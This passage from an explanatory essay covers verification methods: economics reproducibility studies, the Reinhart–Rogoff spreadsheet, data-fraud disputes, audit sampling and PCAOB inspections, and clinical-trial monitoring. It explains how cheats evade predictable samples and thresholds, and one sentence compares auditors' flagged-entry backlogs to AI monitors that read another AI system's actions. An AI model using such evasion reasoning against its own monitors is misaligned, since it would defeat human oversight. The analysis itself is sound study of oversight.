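| Dewald and co-authors, 1986 | 54 studies | 4 reproduced (7%) |
| McCullough and co-authors, 2006 | 186 articles, 62 with an archive | 14 reproduced (8% of all, 23% of those with an archive) |
| Chang and Li, 2015 | 67 papers | 22 reproduced (33%) without the authors' help |
| Trisovic and co-authors, 2022 | Over 9,000 R files | 26% ran without an error, 44% after automatic cleaning |
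| Fišar and colleagues, before the policy | 334 articles, 42 with a package | 55% of those with a package, about 7% of all |
| Fišar and colleagues, after the policy | 447 articles at the start | 68%, or 95% where reviewers had the data and could run the software |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2026 | 110 articles | Over 85% |
| Miske and colleagues, 2026 | 600 papers, 143 tested | 54% of those tested exactly, 74% at least approximately |
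| *Scaling Reproducibility*, 2026 | 384 studies | 30% before the journals adopted transparency rules, 80% after |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Chang and Li, for example, required only a match with a paper's main qualitative result, while Miske and colleagues counted a result as approximately reproduced if it was within 15% of the original (or within 0.05 for a p-value). Comparisons within the same journal are more informative, and the two in the table both show a large improvement. Changing habits among researchers may explain some of it, but only 12% of *Management Science* authors provided a package when it was optional, so the rule probably explains most of the improvement at that journal.

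*Management Science* reached 95% without the AEA's full check. Its volunteer editors check that each package is complete and try to run the code, but they don't compare the output with the paper. Authors may be more careful simply because strangers will be able to run their files. Nobody seems to have tested how much the full check adds. That would be useful to know because the AEA Data Editor expects a budget cut.

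Missing data is now a bigger obstacle than broken code. For 29% of the *Management Science* articles under the new policy, reviewers could not get some or all of the data. Miske and colleagues obtained data from authors for only about a quarter of the 600 papers they studied. According to their accepted manuscript, they reproduced 88% of papers at least approximately when they had both data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

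The 85% figure from Brodeur and colleagues is probably high. Brodeur's manuscript of the paper describes the sample as very selective, because all the journals enforce data-sharing rules and most teams chose which article to work on. Reproducible papers can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reported coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages.

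The teams also tested robustness by changing the analysis, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The rate fell to 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the 72% figure may also be too high.

Repeating a study with new data is an even harder test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated tests of 274 published claims and got a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 151 (55%). A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the new participants or circumstances may differ.

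### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth in 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009, grouping the years by each country's public debt as a share of GDP. Growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending widely cited the paper. It appeared in the AEA's *Papers and Proceedings*, where even now the data editor gives papers only a cursory review.

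Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figures for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. In 2013 he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published what they had found in it. These are the ten countries whose debt was ever above 90%:

| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years (%) | Figure used in the paper (%) |
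|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8 | Left out |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6 | Left out |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0 | Left out |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6 | −7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| United States | 4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The published figure is the plain average of the last column:

$$\frac{2.9+2.4+1.0+0.7-7.9+2.4-2.0}{7} \approx -0.1$$

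Reinhart and Rogoff's average for high-debt countries left out Belgium because a spreadsheet formula stopped five rows too early. They also left out the high-debt years of the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, so New Zealand's only remaining high-debt year was 1951. Its economy shrank by 7.6% that year, but a copying error made this 7.9%. Because Reinhart and Rogoff gave every country equal weight, that one year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 high-debt years.

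Extending the formula to include Belgium raises the average from −0.1% to 0.3%. Restoring the missing years and correcting the copying slip raises it to 1.9%. Weighting each country by its number of years, as Herndon, Ash and Pollin preferred, gives 2.2%. The spreadsheet error accounts for only a small part of the difference, though it got most of the publicity.

The rest is harder to divide between the missing years and the weighting, because either change stops a single year in New Zealand from dominating the result. Changing the weighting straight after the formula raises the average from 0.3% to 1.9%, and restoring the missing years then adds only the last 0.3 points.

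Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but denied leaving out years selectively, saying they were still assembling the data for those years when they wrote the paper. They defended equal weights as a way to stop countries with long spells of high debt, such as Greece, from dominating the average. They also pointed out that the paper gave a median growth rate of 1.6% for the high-debt group, and that even their critics' figures show lower growth when debt is above 90% of GDP.

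They had a point about the weights, because 19 consecutive years in Greece are not 19 independent tests of debt's effect, so giving each year full weight also has problems. But the corrected gap in growth between the two highest debt groups is only 1 percentage point (3.2% against 2.2%), compared with 2.9 in the paper. Neither version shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

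Recalculating the original spreadsheet would have given −0.1% every time. Herndon needed the file to read the formula and see which figures it used.

### When the data are false

Herndon, Ash and Pollin worked with real growth figures. If a researcher invents the data, the code may still run perfectly and the result may hold under every change to the analysis.

In *When contact changes minds* (2014), Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a single conversation with a gay canvasser could make voters more supportive of same-sex marriage for months. LaCour, a graduate student, was responsible for the data. Researchers David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and started a similar one, but far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. They contacted the survey company they believed he had used. The company said it had never heard of the project and couldn't have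 done some of the work he described.

With Peter Aronow, they also found that the first round of answers closely matched those in an existing national survey, and that later answers changed with suspicious regularity. Such statistical tests can sometimes expose invented data. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. LaCour admitted misdescribing his funding and the payments to participants, but stood by the findings. He could not produce the original survey data, and said he had deleted it to protect participants. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015 without his agreement.

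The posted dataset helped the critics because they could compare it with the national survey. But the call to the company was an external confirmation, like an auditor's letter to a bank, and rerunning the analysis could not have replaced it. Broockman and Kalla later ran a real canvassing experiment in Miami and found that conversations could durably reduce prejudice against transgender people, so LaCour's general idea may have been partly right.

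The dispute over Francesca Gino, a former professor at Harvard Business School, is about whether somebody altered data after it was collected. She denies any misconduct. In July 2021 the bloggers at Data Colada, which investigates research fraud, told the school they believed she had manipulated data in several studies, according to *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026). In 2023 they published their evidence, which included out-of-order rows in a spreadsheet.

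That spreadsheet came from an experiment on whether people report their earnings more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Simonsohn (2026), one of the bloggers Gino sued, sets out Harvard's evidence about the spreadsheet in *Metadata Falsificada*. A research assistant emailed Gino the data on 16 July 2010, with 98 observations. Two days later, Gino sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 observations and many changed values. The assistant later happened to send the data again, without the changes. Running the analysis on the 101-row file could not have revealed the discrepancy, which was found only because an earlier copy existed.

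Simonsohn argues that nobody but Gino had time to make the changes. Gino's lawyer, quoted by The Harvard Crimson, said that Harvard had found no evidence that she modified data and that none of the co-authors or assistants interviewed believed she had.

In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found the correct dataset and that it matched the published results. But a match with the published results doesn't show which file is the original. Harvard accuses her of fabricating the file. Its forensic expert found that Excel had last saved the file in September 2023, while the computer's catalogue dated it to July 2010, and concluded that somebody had backdated it. Gino swore in an affidavit that the file is genuine and that she found it among materials from her old office.

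Harvard's internal investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. The court had already dismissed her defamation claims (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*). On 2 November 2026 Judge Myong Joun granted Harvard summary judgment on all eight of her remaining claims, including breach of contract and sex discrimination. He emphasised that he was not deciding whether she had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*).

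Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider the contract claim or to let a higher court consider it. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that there was no final judgment as of 30 November. Harvard's defamation counterclaim over the disputed file was still pending, as was its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed.

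## From checking every entry to checking a sample in financial audit

A data editor can rerun every calculation in a replication package because a computer does most of the work. A financial auditor has to compare entries in the books with invoices, delivery notes and bank records, and a large company makes millions of entries a year. Auditors therefore check some of the entries and draw a conclusion about the rest.

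### From vouchers to test checks

An auditor of a small Victorian firm could compare every payment with its *voucher*, the receipt or invoice behind it. As railways, banks and manufacturers grew, this took more time than their shareholders would pay for, so auditors turned to *test checks*. For instance, they might check every payment in March and, if they found nothing wrong, assume the other eleven months were also correct.

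English judges accepted this. In the London and General Bank case of 1895, Lord Justice Lindley remarked that when nothing has made people in business suspicious, they check a few cases and trust the others. He expected more care once something looked wrong.

As auditors checked fewer entries, they began to examine how well the company checked itself. Guidance published by the Federal Reserve Board in 1929 let American auditors rely on testing a sample where a company had good internal checks, such as separate clerks for separate books. Where those checks were weak, auditors might have to verify most or all of the transactions. Auditors also came to claim less, giving an opinion that the accounts as a whole were fair, whereas their predecessors had often certified them as correct.

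None of this settled how many payments auditors needed to check. In 1933 the American accountant Lewis Carman used probability to work out how likely a test of a given size was to find a fraud. In the early 1960s the accounting firm Haskins & Sells brought in a statistician, Frederick Stephan, and built a sampling method for everyday audits. Historians have written little about this change. *From common sense to expertise* (Power, 1992) is one of the few studies of it.

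Statistical sampling never became compulsory. The PCAOB's *AU Section 350*, an older American standard dating from a 1981 statement, let auditors use either statistical samples or samples based on judgement, and they still can.

### What a clean sample tells the auditor

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the entries is wrong and the auditor picks $n$ of them at random. Each pick misses the errors with probability $1-p$, so if the ledger is much larger than the sample,

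$$P(\text{at least one error in the sample}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 299, this comes to 95%. Auditors say that 299 clean entries give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong. More exactly, if 1% or more were wrong, a sample of this size would contain an error at least 95% of the time.

A quick approximation is $n \approx 3/p$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. The auditor needs about 60 clean entries to conclude that the error rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. If one of the 299 entries is wrong, the auditor can conclude with the same confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.6%.

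The size of a ledger has little effect on how many entries auditors need to sample, which is why sampling saved large companies so much money. If 1% of entries are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95.3% chance of including at least one error in a ledger of 10,000 entries and a 95.0% chance in a ledger of 10 million.

### Sampling pounds instead of invoices

When auditors sample entries at random, they are as likely to pick an invoice for £20 as one for £200,000, but they care mostly about the large one. *Monetary unit sampling*, the method developed at Haskins & Sells, gives every pound in the ledger an equal chance of selection. The auditor then checks the whole invoice that contains the selected pound.

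Say customers owe a company £10 million according to its books, and the auditor can tolerate an error of £500,000. For 95% confidence with no errors in the sample, the factor is again 3.0:

$$n = \frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 3.0}{500{,}000} = 60$$

Sixty selections from £10 million means one every £166,667. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first £166,667, say the 40,000th pound, and counts on from there:

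| Invoice | Amount (£) | Running total (£) | Selected pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25,000 | 25,000 | None |
| B | 50,000 | 75,000 | 40,000th |
| C | 120,000 | 195,000 | None |
| D | 200,000 | 395,000 | 206,667th and 373,334th |

Before the auditor picks the starting point, invoice B has a 30% chance of selection (50,000/166,667). If B is fake, the sample will miss it seven times in ten. Invoice D is larger than the interval, so the sample always includes it.

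Someone who wants to steal £500,000 through false invoices gains little by splitting the amount. The sample is certain to include a single false invoice for £500,000. If he scatters ten false invoices for £50,000 each through the ledger, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 97%, and with 500 invoices for £1,000 each it is still about 95%. The sample is much more likely to miss the fraud if he steals less. By setting the tolerable error at £500,000, the auditor has in effect agreed to miss most £50,000 frauds, which the company's owners may not realise.

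The sample of 60 is also large enough only if it contains no errors. Suppose invoice B should have been £40,000, so the books overstate it by 20%. The auditor assumes that the rest of that interval is overstated by the same proportion, which gives a likely error of £33,333. With an allowance for errors the sample may have missed, the upper limit rises from £500,000 to about £558,000. The auditor then has to test more or get the company to correct its figures. Auditors who expect a few errors start with a larger sample.

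This method is poor at finding amounts that are too small. An invoice recorded at £1,000 that should be £100,000 has a 0.6% chance of selection, and one that the company left out of the ledger has no chance. To find missing invoices, the auditor has to start from records outside the ledger, such as delivery notes.

### How trust in controls shrinks the sample

The factor of 3.0 suits an auditor who will accept a 5% risk of missing a serious error and has no other evidence. Auditors who trust the company's own controls can accept more risk from the sample. They justify this with the *audit risk model*:

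$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a serious error gets into the records in the first place. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or correct it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100%, the sample from the £10 million ledger depends on control risk like this:

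| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Factor | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3.0 | 60 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.3 | 46 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.4 | 28 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.7 | 14 |

An auditor who trusts the controls enough can therefore check 14 items instead of 60. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current American sampling standard, distinguishes between two ways of misjudging the controls. An auditor who underrates them ordinarily wastes time on extra tests, but the audit still works, whereas one who overrates them may miss a serious error.

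The model looks more exact than it is, since auditors seldom have a measured failure rate for a control. Control risk also depends on who is breaking the rules. A control that stops 90% of clerks' mistakes may stop none of the chief financial officer's false entries, as at WorldCom. The directors who investigated that fraud found that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had concentrated on assessing risks and controls at the expense of testing entries. Monetary unit sampling of the additions to WorldCom's assets would certainly have selected the $560 million entry if the sampling interval had been smaller than that.

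The US Department of Defense has the opposite problem, because its systems are hard to trust. It failed its ninth annual audit in a row in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The department has some 149 financial management systems, many of them inadequate. To avoid relying on the oldest, officials drew statistical samples through a newer data platform connected to 61 core systems. This works around bad software, but a sample can only represent the list it comes from, so if a warehouse full of spare parts is missing from the list, no sample will include it.

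### Rare frauds and predictable samples

Random sampling measures common errors well. If 5% of 100,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 errors, and the auditor's estimate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate.

If only one of the 100,000 entries is false, an auditor who checks 300 has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Ten yearly audits of the same size, each with one false entry, would have about a 3% chance of finding even one of them. The auditor would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000 entries to have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry in one audit.

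These figures assume that dishonest staff can't tell which entries the auditor will check. Suppose they have made 1,000 false entries among the 100,000. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the auditor always tests March, the staff can keep March clean, and the chance falls to zero. If the auditor checks only invoices above £10,000, the staff can write false ones for £9,900.

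The auditor should therefore draw the sample after the company has closed its books, just as Clark and Wilson's firm had to pick the storekeeper after the buyer placed the order. Once the company learns what is in the sample, it should also have as little time as possible to produce the evidence. Suppose a company claims to have stock in 20 warehouses, but five are empty. If the auditor announces next week's four visits, managers can truck goods to those four warehouses. If the auditor instead picks four at random and sends people to all of them on the same morning without warning, the chance of finding at least one empty warehouse is 72%.

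Surprise checks don't help much in finding a single false entry among 100,000, so auditors also search for entries that seem suspicious. These include entries made just before the accounts close, entries by people who don't normally make them, and large round amounts like the one WorldCom's internal auditors spotted. If the search narrows the 100,000 entries to 500, the auditor can check them all, but this only helps if the false one is among them.

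A cheat who knows the search criteria can avoid them, for example by changing £500,000 to £487,316. An auditor who checks only suspicious entries also learns nothing about the error rate in the rest. It makes sense to choose some entries for risk and others at random.

Even then, the auditor has to recognise a false entry after selecting it. A larger sample at McKesson & Robbins would only have given the auditors more forged invoices to accept as genuine.

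### What inspectors find in audits

The PCAOB samples audits in much the same way. According to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), it picks some for their risk and others by methods that include random selection, and the audit firms cannot influence the choice. Inspectors then review parts of each audit selected.

Inspectors put their most serious findings about an audit in Part I.A of the inspection report. A *Part I.A deficiency* means that, in their view, the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence when it signed its opinion on the company's accounts, its controls over financial reporting, or both.

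In 2025 inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found such deficiencies in 23%, as Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports. This table combines Jha's figures for 2024 and 2025 with the PCAOB's for 2023:

| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US | 26% | 20% | 8% |
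| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, put the share of inspected audits with faults in 2025 at 5% for both Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, with 64 audits reviewed at each firm. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%. Audits of brokerage firms did much worse, with faults in 66% of those inspectors selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

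Inspectors look for risky audits, so 23% is not an estimate of the share of all audits that are deficient. A deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, either. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) lists only one company that had to restate its accounts among the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 at the six largest firms. The Center represents the audit industry, and its figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds the error, and an auditor without enough evidence is less likely to find it.

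It is also unclear how much audits have improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have given the Big Four a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, compared with the actual 8%. The post estimates the probability that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 at about 1 in 14,000. But that calculation assumes random sampling, and the rate could also have fallen because inspectors changed which audits they picked.

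The post itself suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission had cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, though all four had the same date the year before. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the Commission to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

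The trade blog Going Concern counters in *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* that the new board arrived after the 2025 inspections. Its members therefore could not have influenced the fieldwork, but they were in office when the final reports came out. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's chairman said in October 2026 that the organisation was still trying to identify the causes. One way to find out would be for a separate team to re-inspect audit files from both years without knowing the original findings.

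### Testing every entry by computer

Software now lets auditors go back to examining every entry, though a computer rather than a person reads each one. The software can recalculate every invoice in the ledger or match every recorded sale to an order, a delivery and a payment. When the data are enough to settle a question, such as whether the sums are right, the auditor no longer needs a sample.

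The PCAOB has amended its rules to cover this kind of work, which it calls technology-assisted analysis. Under its *Auditing Standards*, the new wording of AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year ends in December, it first applies to the 2026 accounts, so inspectors have yet to report on how well it works.

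The new rules do not require auditors to test every entry. An auditor who uses software to flag entries for investigation must consider whether those entries reveal an error, a weak control or a risk the auditor had overlooked. An analysis used for two purposes must meet the requirements of both. If the company passes on electronic information from an outsider, such as a bank's data, the auditor must also consider whether the company could have changed it, a risk illustrated by the forged bank statements at PFGBest.

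Even when software reads every entry, an auditor still has to check the ones it flags. Suppose a ledger has a million entries, ten of them false, and the software flags 1% of all entries, including nine of the false ones. The software has missed only one false entry, but the auditor now has 10,000 flagged entries to check, and all but nine are legitimate. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take over 3,300 hours, or about two years' work for one person. AI monitors create a similar backlog when they read everything another AI system does.

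The auditor can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the false entries. Or the auditor can investigate a random 300 of the 10,000, which gives a 24% chance of including at least one of the nine. A random 300 of the whole million would give only a 0.3% chance, so the software helps a great deal, but the auditor is still relying on a sample. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, warns that scanning a whole population does not replace a sample when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about items nobody has examined.

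The Pentagon's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that passing the audit is "ultimately a time problem" and that AI lets auditors test more data. More testing saves time where the records match, but where they don't, somebody still has to find the missing invoice or count the spare parts. An audit firm that leaves flagged entries unexamined also takes a new risk. If one later turns out to be fraudulent, the firm's files will show that its software had flagged it.

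## Monitoring clinical trials without checking every data point

A large clinical trial may run in more than a hundred hospitals, whose staff copy figures from patients' medical records into the trial's database. The *sponsor* (the company or institute responsible for the trial) relies on these figures, as do the regulators who decide whether to approve a drug. Like the auditors of small Victorian firms, many sponsors tried to check every entry.

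In *source data verification* (SDV), a monitor working for the sponsor visits the hospital and compares each entry on a patient's *case report form*, which feeds the trial's database, with the patient's record. If the record gives a blood pressure of 142 and the form says 124, the monitor queries it and the staff correct the form. SDV tests only whether the form matches the record, so if a nurse misread the gauge and wrote 124 in both places, the monitor will find nothing wrong.

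*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of drug companies in Sweden that put on-site monitoring of this kind at up to 25% of a trial's total cost. *Research monitoring practices in critical care research* cites an estimate of 25–40% for all monitoring-related costs. Both figures cover more than source data verification, because monitors do other work on the same visits, such as inspecting the hospital's pharmacy. The ICON6 cancer trial gives a better idea of the labour. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that monitors spent 594 days, about 1.2 per patient, visiting 63 sites to prepare the data for a marketing application, and raised 3,253 queries.

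### How much full verification changes

Sheetz and colleagues examined 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. They attributed a correction to SDV if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a monitor's check and no other query explained it. In the median study, SDV corrected 1.1% of the data. All methods together, including automatic database checks and data managers' queries, corrected 3.7%.

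The researchers worked for drug companies and for Medidata, which sells trial software, so they had an interest in cheaper monitoring. But their counting method probably favoured SDV, because it also credited SDV with errors that monitors found by reading the records more broadly. A bigger weakness is that they could not separate critical data from the rest. In a trial with 500,000 entries, 1.1% is 5,500 corrections, and it matters a great deal whether those fix misspelt drug names or add missing deaths.

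Random copying errors usually do little harm. Suppose blood pressures in a trial have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and 1% of the entries are wrong by 20 mmHg, as often too high as too low. The errors add a little to the variance:

$$15^2 + 0.01 \times 20^2 = 229$$

The standard deviation rises from 15 to about 15.1, and the trial would need about 2% more patients to be as precise as before. But if staff who know which patients are taking the new drug subtract 5 mmHg from each of those patients' readings, a useless drug will appear to have a 5 mmHg benefit, and every form will still match the record.

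Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, compared one trial's results with and without full SDV. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most of the errors were random and did not differ systematically between treatments or hospitals. Correcting the errors did not change the main conclusions but did affect one secondary analysis. The monitors had also missed four ineligible patients.

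A 2024 review, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, found no absolute measure of SDV's accuracy in the literature, so we don't know how often monitors miss such things. The review argues that sponsors shouldn't cut back on SDV without knowing how many critical errors would then go unnoticed. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to full SDV, which sponsors adopted without knowing how many errors it caught.

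### Checking fewer patients

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes ADAMON, a German-led study that randomly assigned hospitals to full or reduced monitoring. It covered 213 sites in 11 academic trials. At 104 sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the other 109, they still checked that patients existed and had consented, but verified other key data for only a sample, usually at least 20% or 50% of patients depending on the site's problems.

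Auditors who did not know which kind of monitoring each site had then checked the files of 1,618 patients for remaining serious violations of the trial's rules or of good practice. They found at least one for 64.2% of patients under full monitoring and 59.2% under reduced monitoring.

These raw figures don't show that less checking is better, because one trial with few violations happened to supply 212 patients to the reduced-monitoring group and only 107 to the full-monitoring group. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the two groups had almost the same violation rate. Full monitoring required 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site, and the data are compatible with it lowering the violation rate by at most 8.2 percentage points.

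Many of the violations were ones SDV can't fix. If a doctor should have ordered a blood test before the next round of chemotherapy and didn't, comparing the form with the record won't produce the missing result. Brosteanu and colleagues also found no sign that hospitals did better with later patients after monitors had visited, and they blamed some of the violations on needlessly complicated trial rules.

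Full monitoring may have left fewer serious adverse events unreported, which matters because patients' safety depends on these reports. The auditors found 50 events that hospitals had never reported among the 863 patients under reduced monitoring, compared with 23 among the 755 under full monitoring. These counts are unadjusted, so some of the gap may come from the mix of trials.

OPTIMON, a French randomised study, compared monitoring based on the drug industry's usual practice with risk-based monitoring, which is adapted to the risk to patients. It planned to enrol 1,800 patients, according to Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), a systematic review of eight studies, pooled two large comparisons of these approaches, evidently ADAMON and OPTIMON. Patients under risk-based monitoring were 1.03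 times as likely to have a serious finding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers had moderate confidence that the cheaper, risk-based approach was no worse. The interval is wide enough to allow for a third more patients with serious findings, partly because one of the two studies was imprecise.

START, an HIV treatment trial, went further and stopped visiting some of its sites. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) compared 99 sites that were visited every year with 97 that received no visits. Staff at every site checked their own work twice a year, and the trial's organisers monitored all the data centrally. Monitoring found serious problems for 6.4% of the 2,107 participants at visited sites and 3.8% of the 2,264 at the others. The higher figure favours visits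 because these are problems that monitoring found, whereas ADAMON's audits counted problems that remained after monitoring.

The visits cost just over $2 million, or about $37,000 for each additional participant found to have a problem. Many of the problems concerned consent or late reporting of medical events, and Wyman Engen and colleagues judged that the visits had limited value for START.

### How risk-based monitoring works

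*Risk-based monitoring* is meant to keep the useful visits and drop the rest. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug in 200 hospitals, for example, the sponsor first identifies the data and processes that patients' safety and the trial's result depend on. These include consent, eligibility, doses, serious adverse events and blood pressure at the end of treatment. A mistake in a patient's recorded height probably doesn't matter.

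Before the trial starts, the sponsor sets limits for the whole trial and for each hospital. A limit for the whole trial might be that no more than 5% of patients may lack a final blood pressure reading. Staff at the sponsor's office watch the data as they arrive, and a hospital that crosses a limit sets off a *trigger*. Monitors visit the hospitals with the most triggers, check the data for a sample of patients, and look for the cause. If several hospitals are making the same mistake, the sponsor may have to rewrite the instructions for all of them.

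The approach depends on triggers that pick out the right hospitals. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this in three British cancer trials, called TEMPER. The triggers included having more than 5% of data missing or in question and leaving over half of queries unanswered for more than three months. The researchers matched 42 hospitals that had set off triggers with 42 similar hospitals that had set off few or none, and monitors visited both groups.

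| Sites with at least one new serious finding | Triggered | Untriggered | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 points (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Excluding re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 points (8.0 to 44.4) |

The first row shows the study's main test, which the triggers failed. Most of the findings concerned consent, mainly *re-consent*, when patients sign again after learning something new, such as a possible side effect. A committee that did not know which sites the triggers had flagged recommended the second comparison before anyone analysed the results, so it deserves more weight than one chosen afterwards. Even so, nearly 60% of the sites that the triggers would not have flagged had a serious problem of another kind.

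Some common triggers had no clear predictive value, including slow return of forms and a large number of patients. Slow answers to queries and the staff's general sense of concern were slightly better predictors. Cochrane combined two studies of triggered visits and got a risk ratio of 1.83 in their favour, but the confidence interval, 0.51 to 6.55, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

### Fraud and central statistics

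On-site monitoring became standard in the 1990s partly because of high-profile fraud cases, according to Stenning and colleagues. Yet studies comparing monitoring methods provide almost no evidence about fraud, because it is too rare. START found no falsified data at any site. But even if its monitors would have spotted every case, finding none at 99 visited sites is compatible with fraud at up to 3% of sites. If one site in 500 invents patients, there was only about a 27% chance that ADAMON's 156 audited sites included such a site.

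ADAMON could not measure deterrence either, because every site knew that auditors were coming. The expected audits gave doctors a reason not to invent data under both kinds of monitoring.

Full SDV is itself a weak defence against a doctor who falsifies the medical record and then copies it correctly onto the form. *Central statistical monitoring* looks instead for hospitals whose data differ oddly from everyone else's. Suppose the standard deviation of blood pressures is 15 mmHg at most hospitals, but only 8 mmHg among the 30 patients at one. People who invent measurements often keep them too close to a typical value. To judge whether the small spread could be luck, a statistician can calculate

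$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{29 \times 8^2}{15^2} \approx 8.2$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $s$ is the hospital's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the usual one. For honest readings that follow a normal distribution, the result should be around 29. It would be as low as 8.2 only about once in 18,000 hospitals.

The hospital may still be innocent, because its blood-pressure monitor may be faulty or its patients may be unusually alike. Like audit software, these tests raise false alarms. A statistician who tests 50 measurements at each of 200 hospitals, with a threshold of one in 100, should expect about 100 false alarms. After an alarm, somebody has to visit the hospital and compare the readings with sources the doctor does not control, such as the machine's memory or the patients.

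The evidence for central monitoring is mostly indirect. Sheetz and colleagues cite a review that considers central statistics better than SDV at detecting falsified data, and a study of one trial in which central checks could have identified 95% of what monitors found on site. That study started from the known findings, which makes identifying them centrally look easier. In START, where central staff didn't know the findings in advance, site visits still found problems that central and local checks had missed.

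### How the rules changed

The main international standard for clinical trials is ICH E6, the Good Clinical Practice guideline, which regulators and the drug industry write together. Its earlier versions described a general need for on-site monitoring and, as quoted in *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring*, allowed trials to rely on central monitoring only "in exceptional circumstances". The guideline did not require anyone to verify every entry, but many sponsors did.

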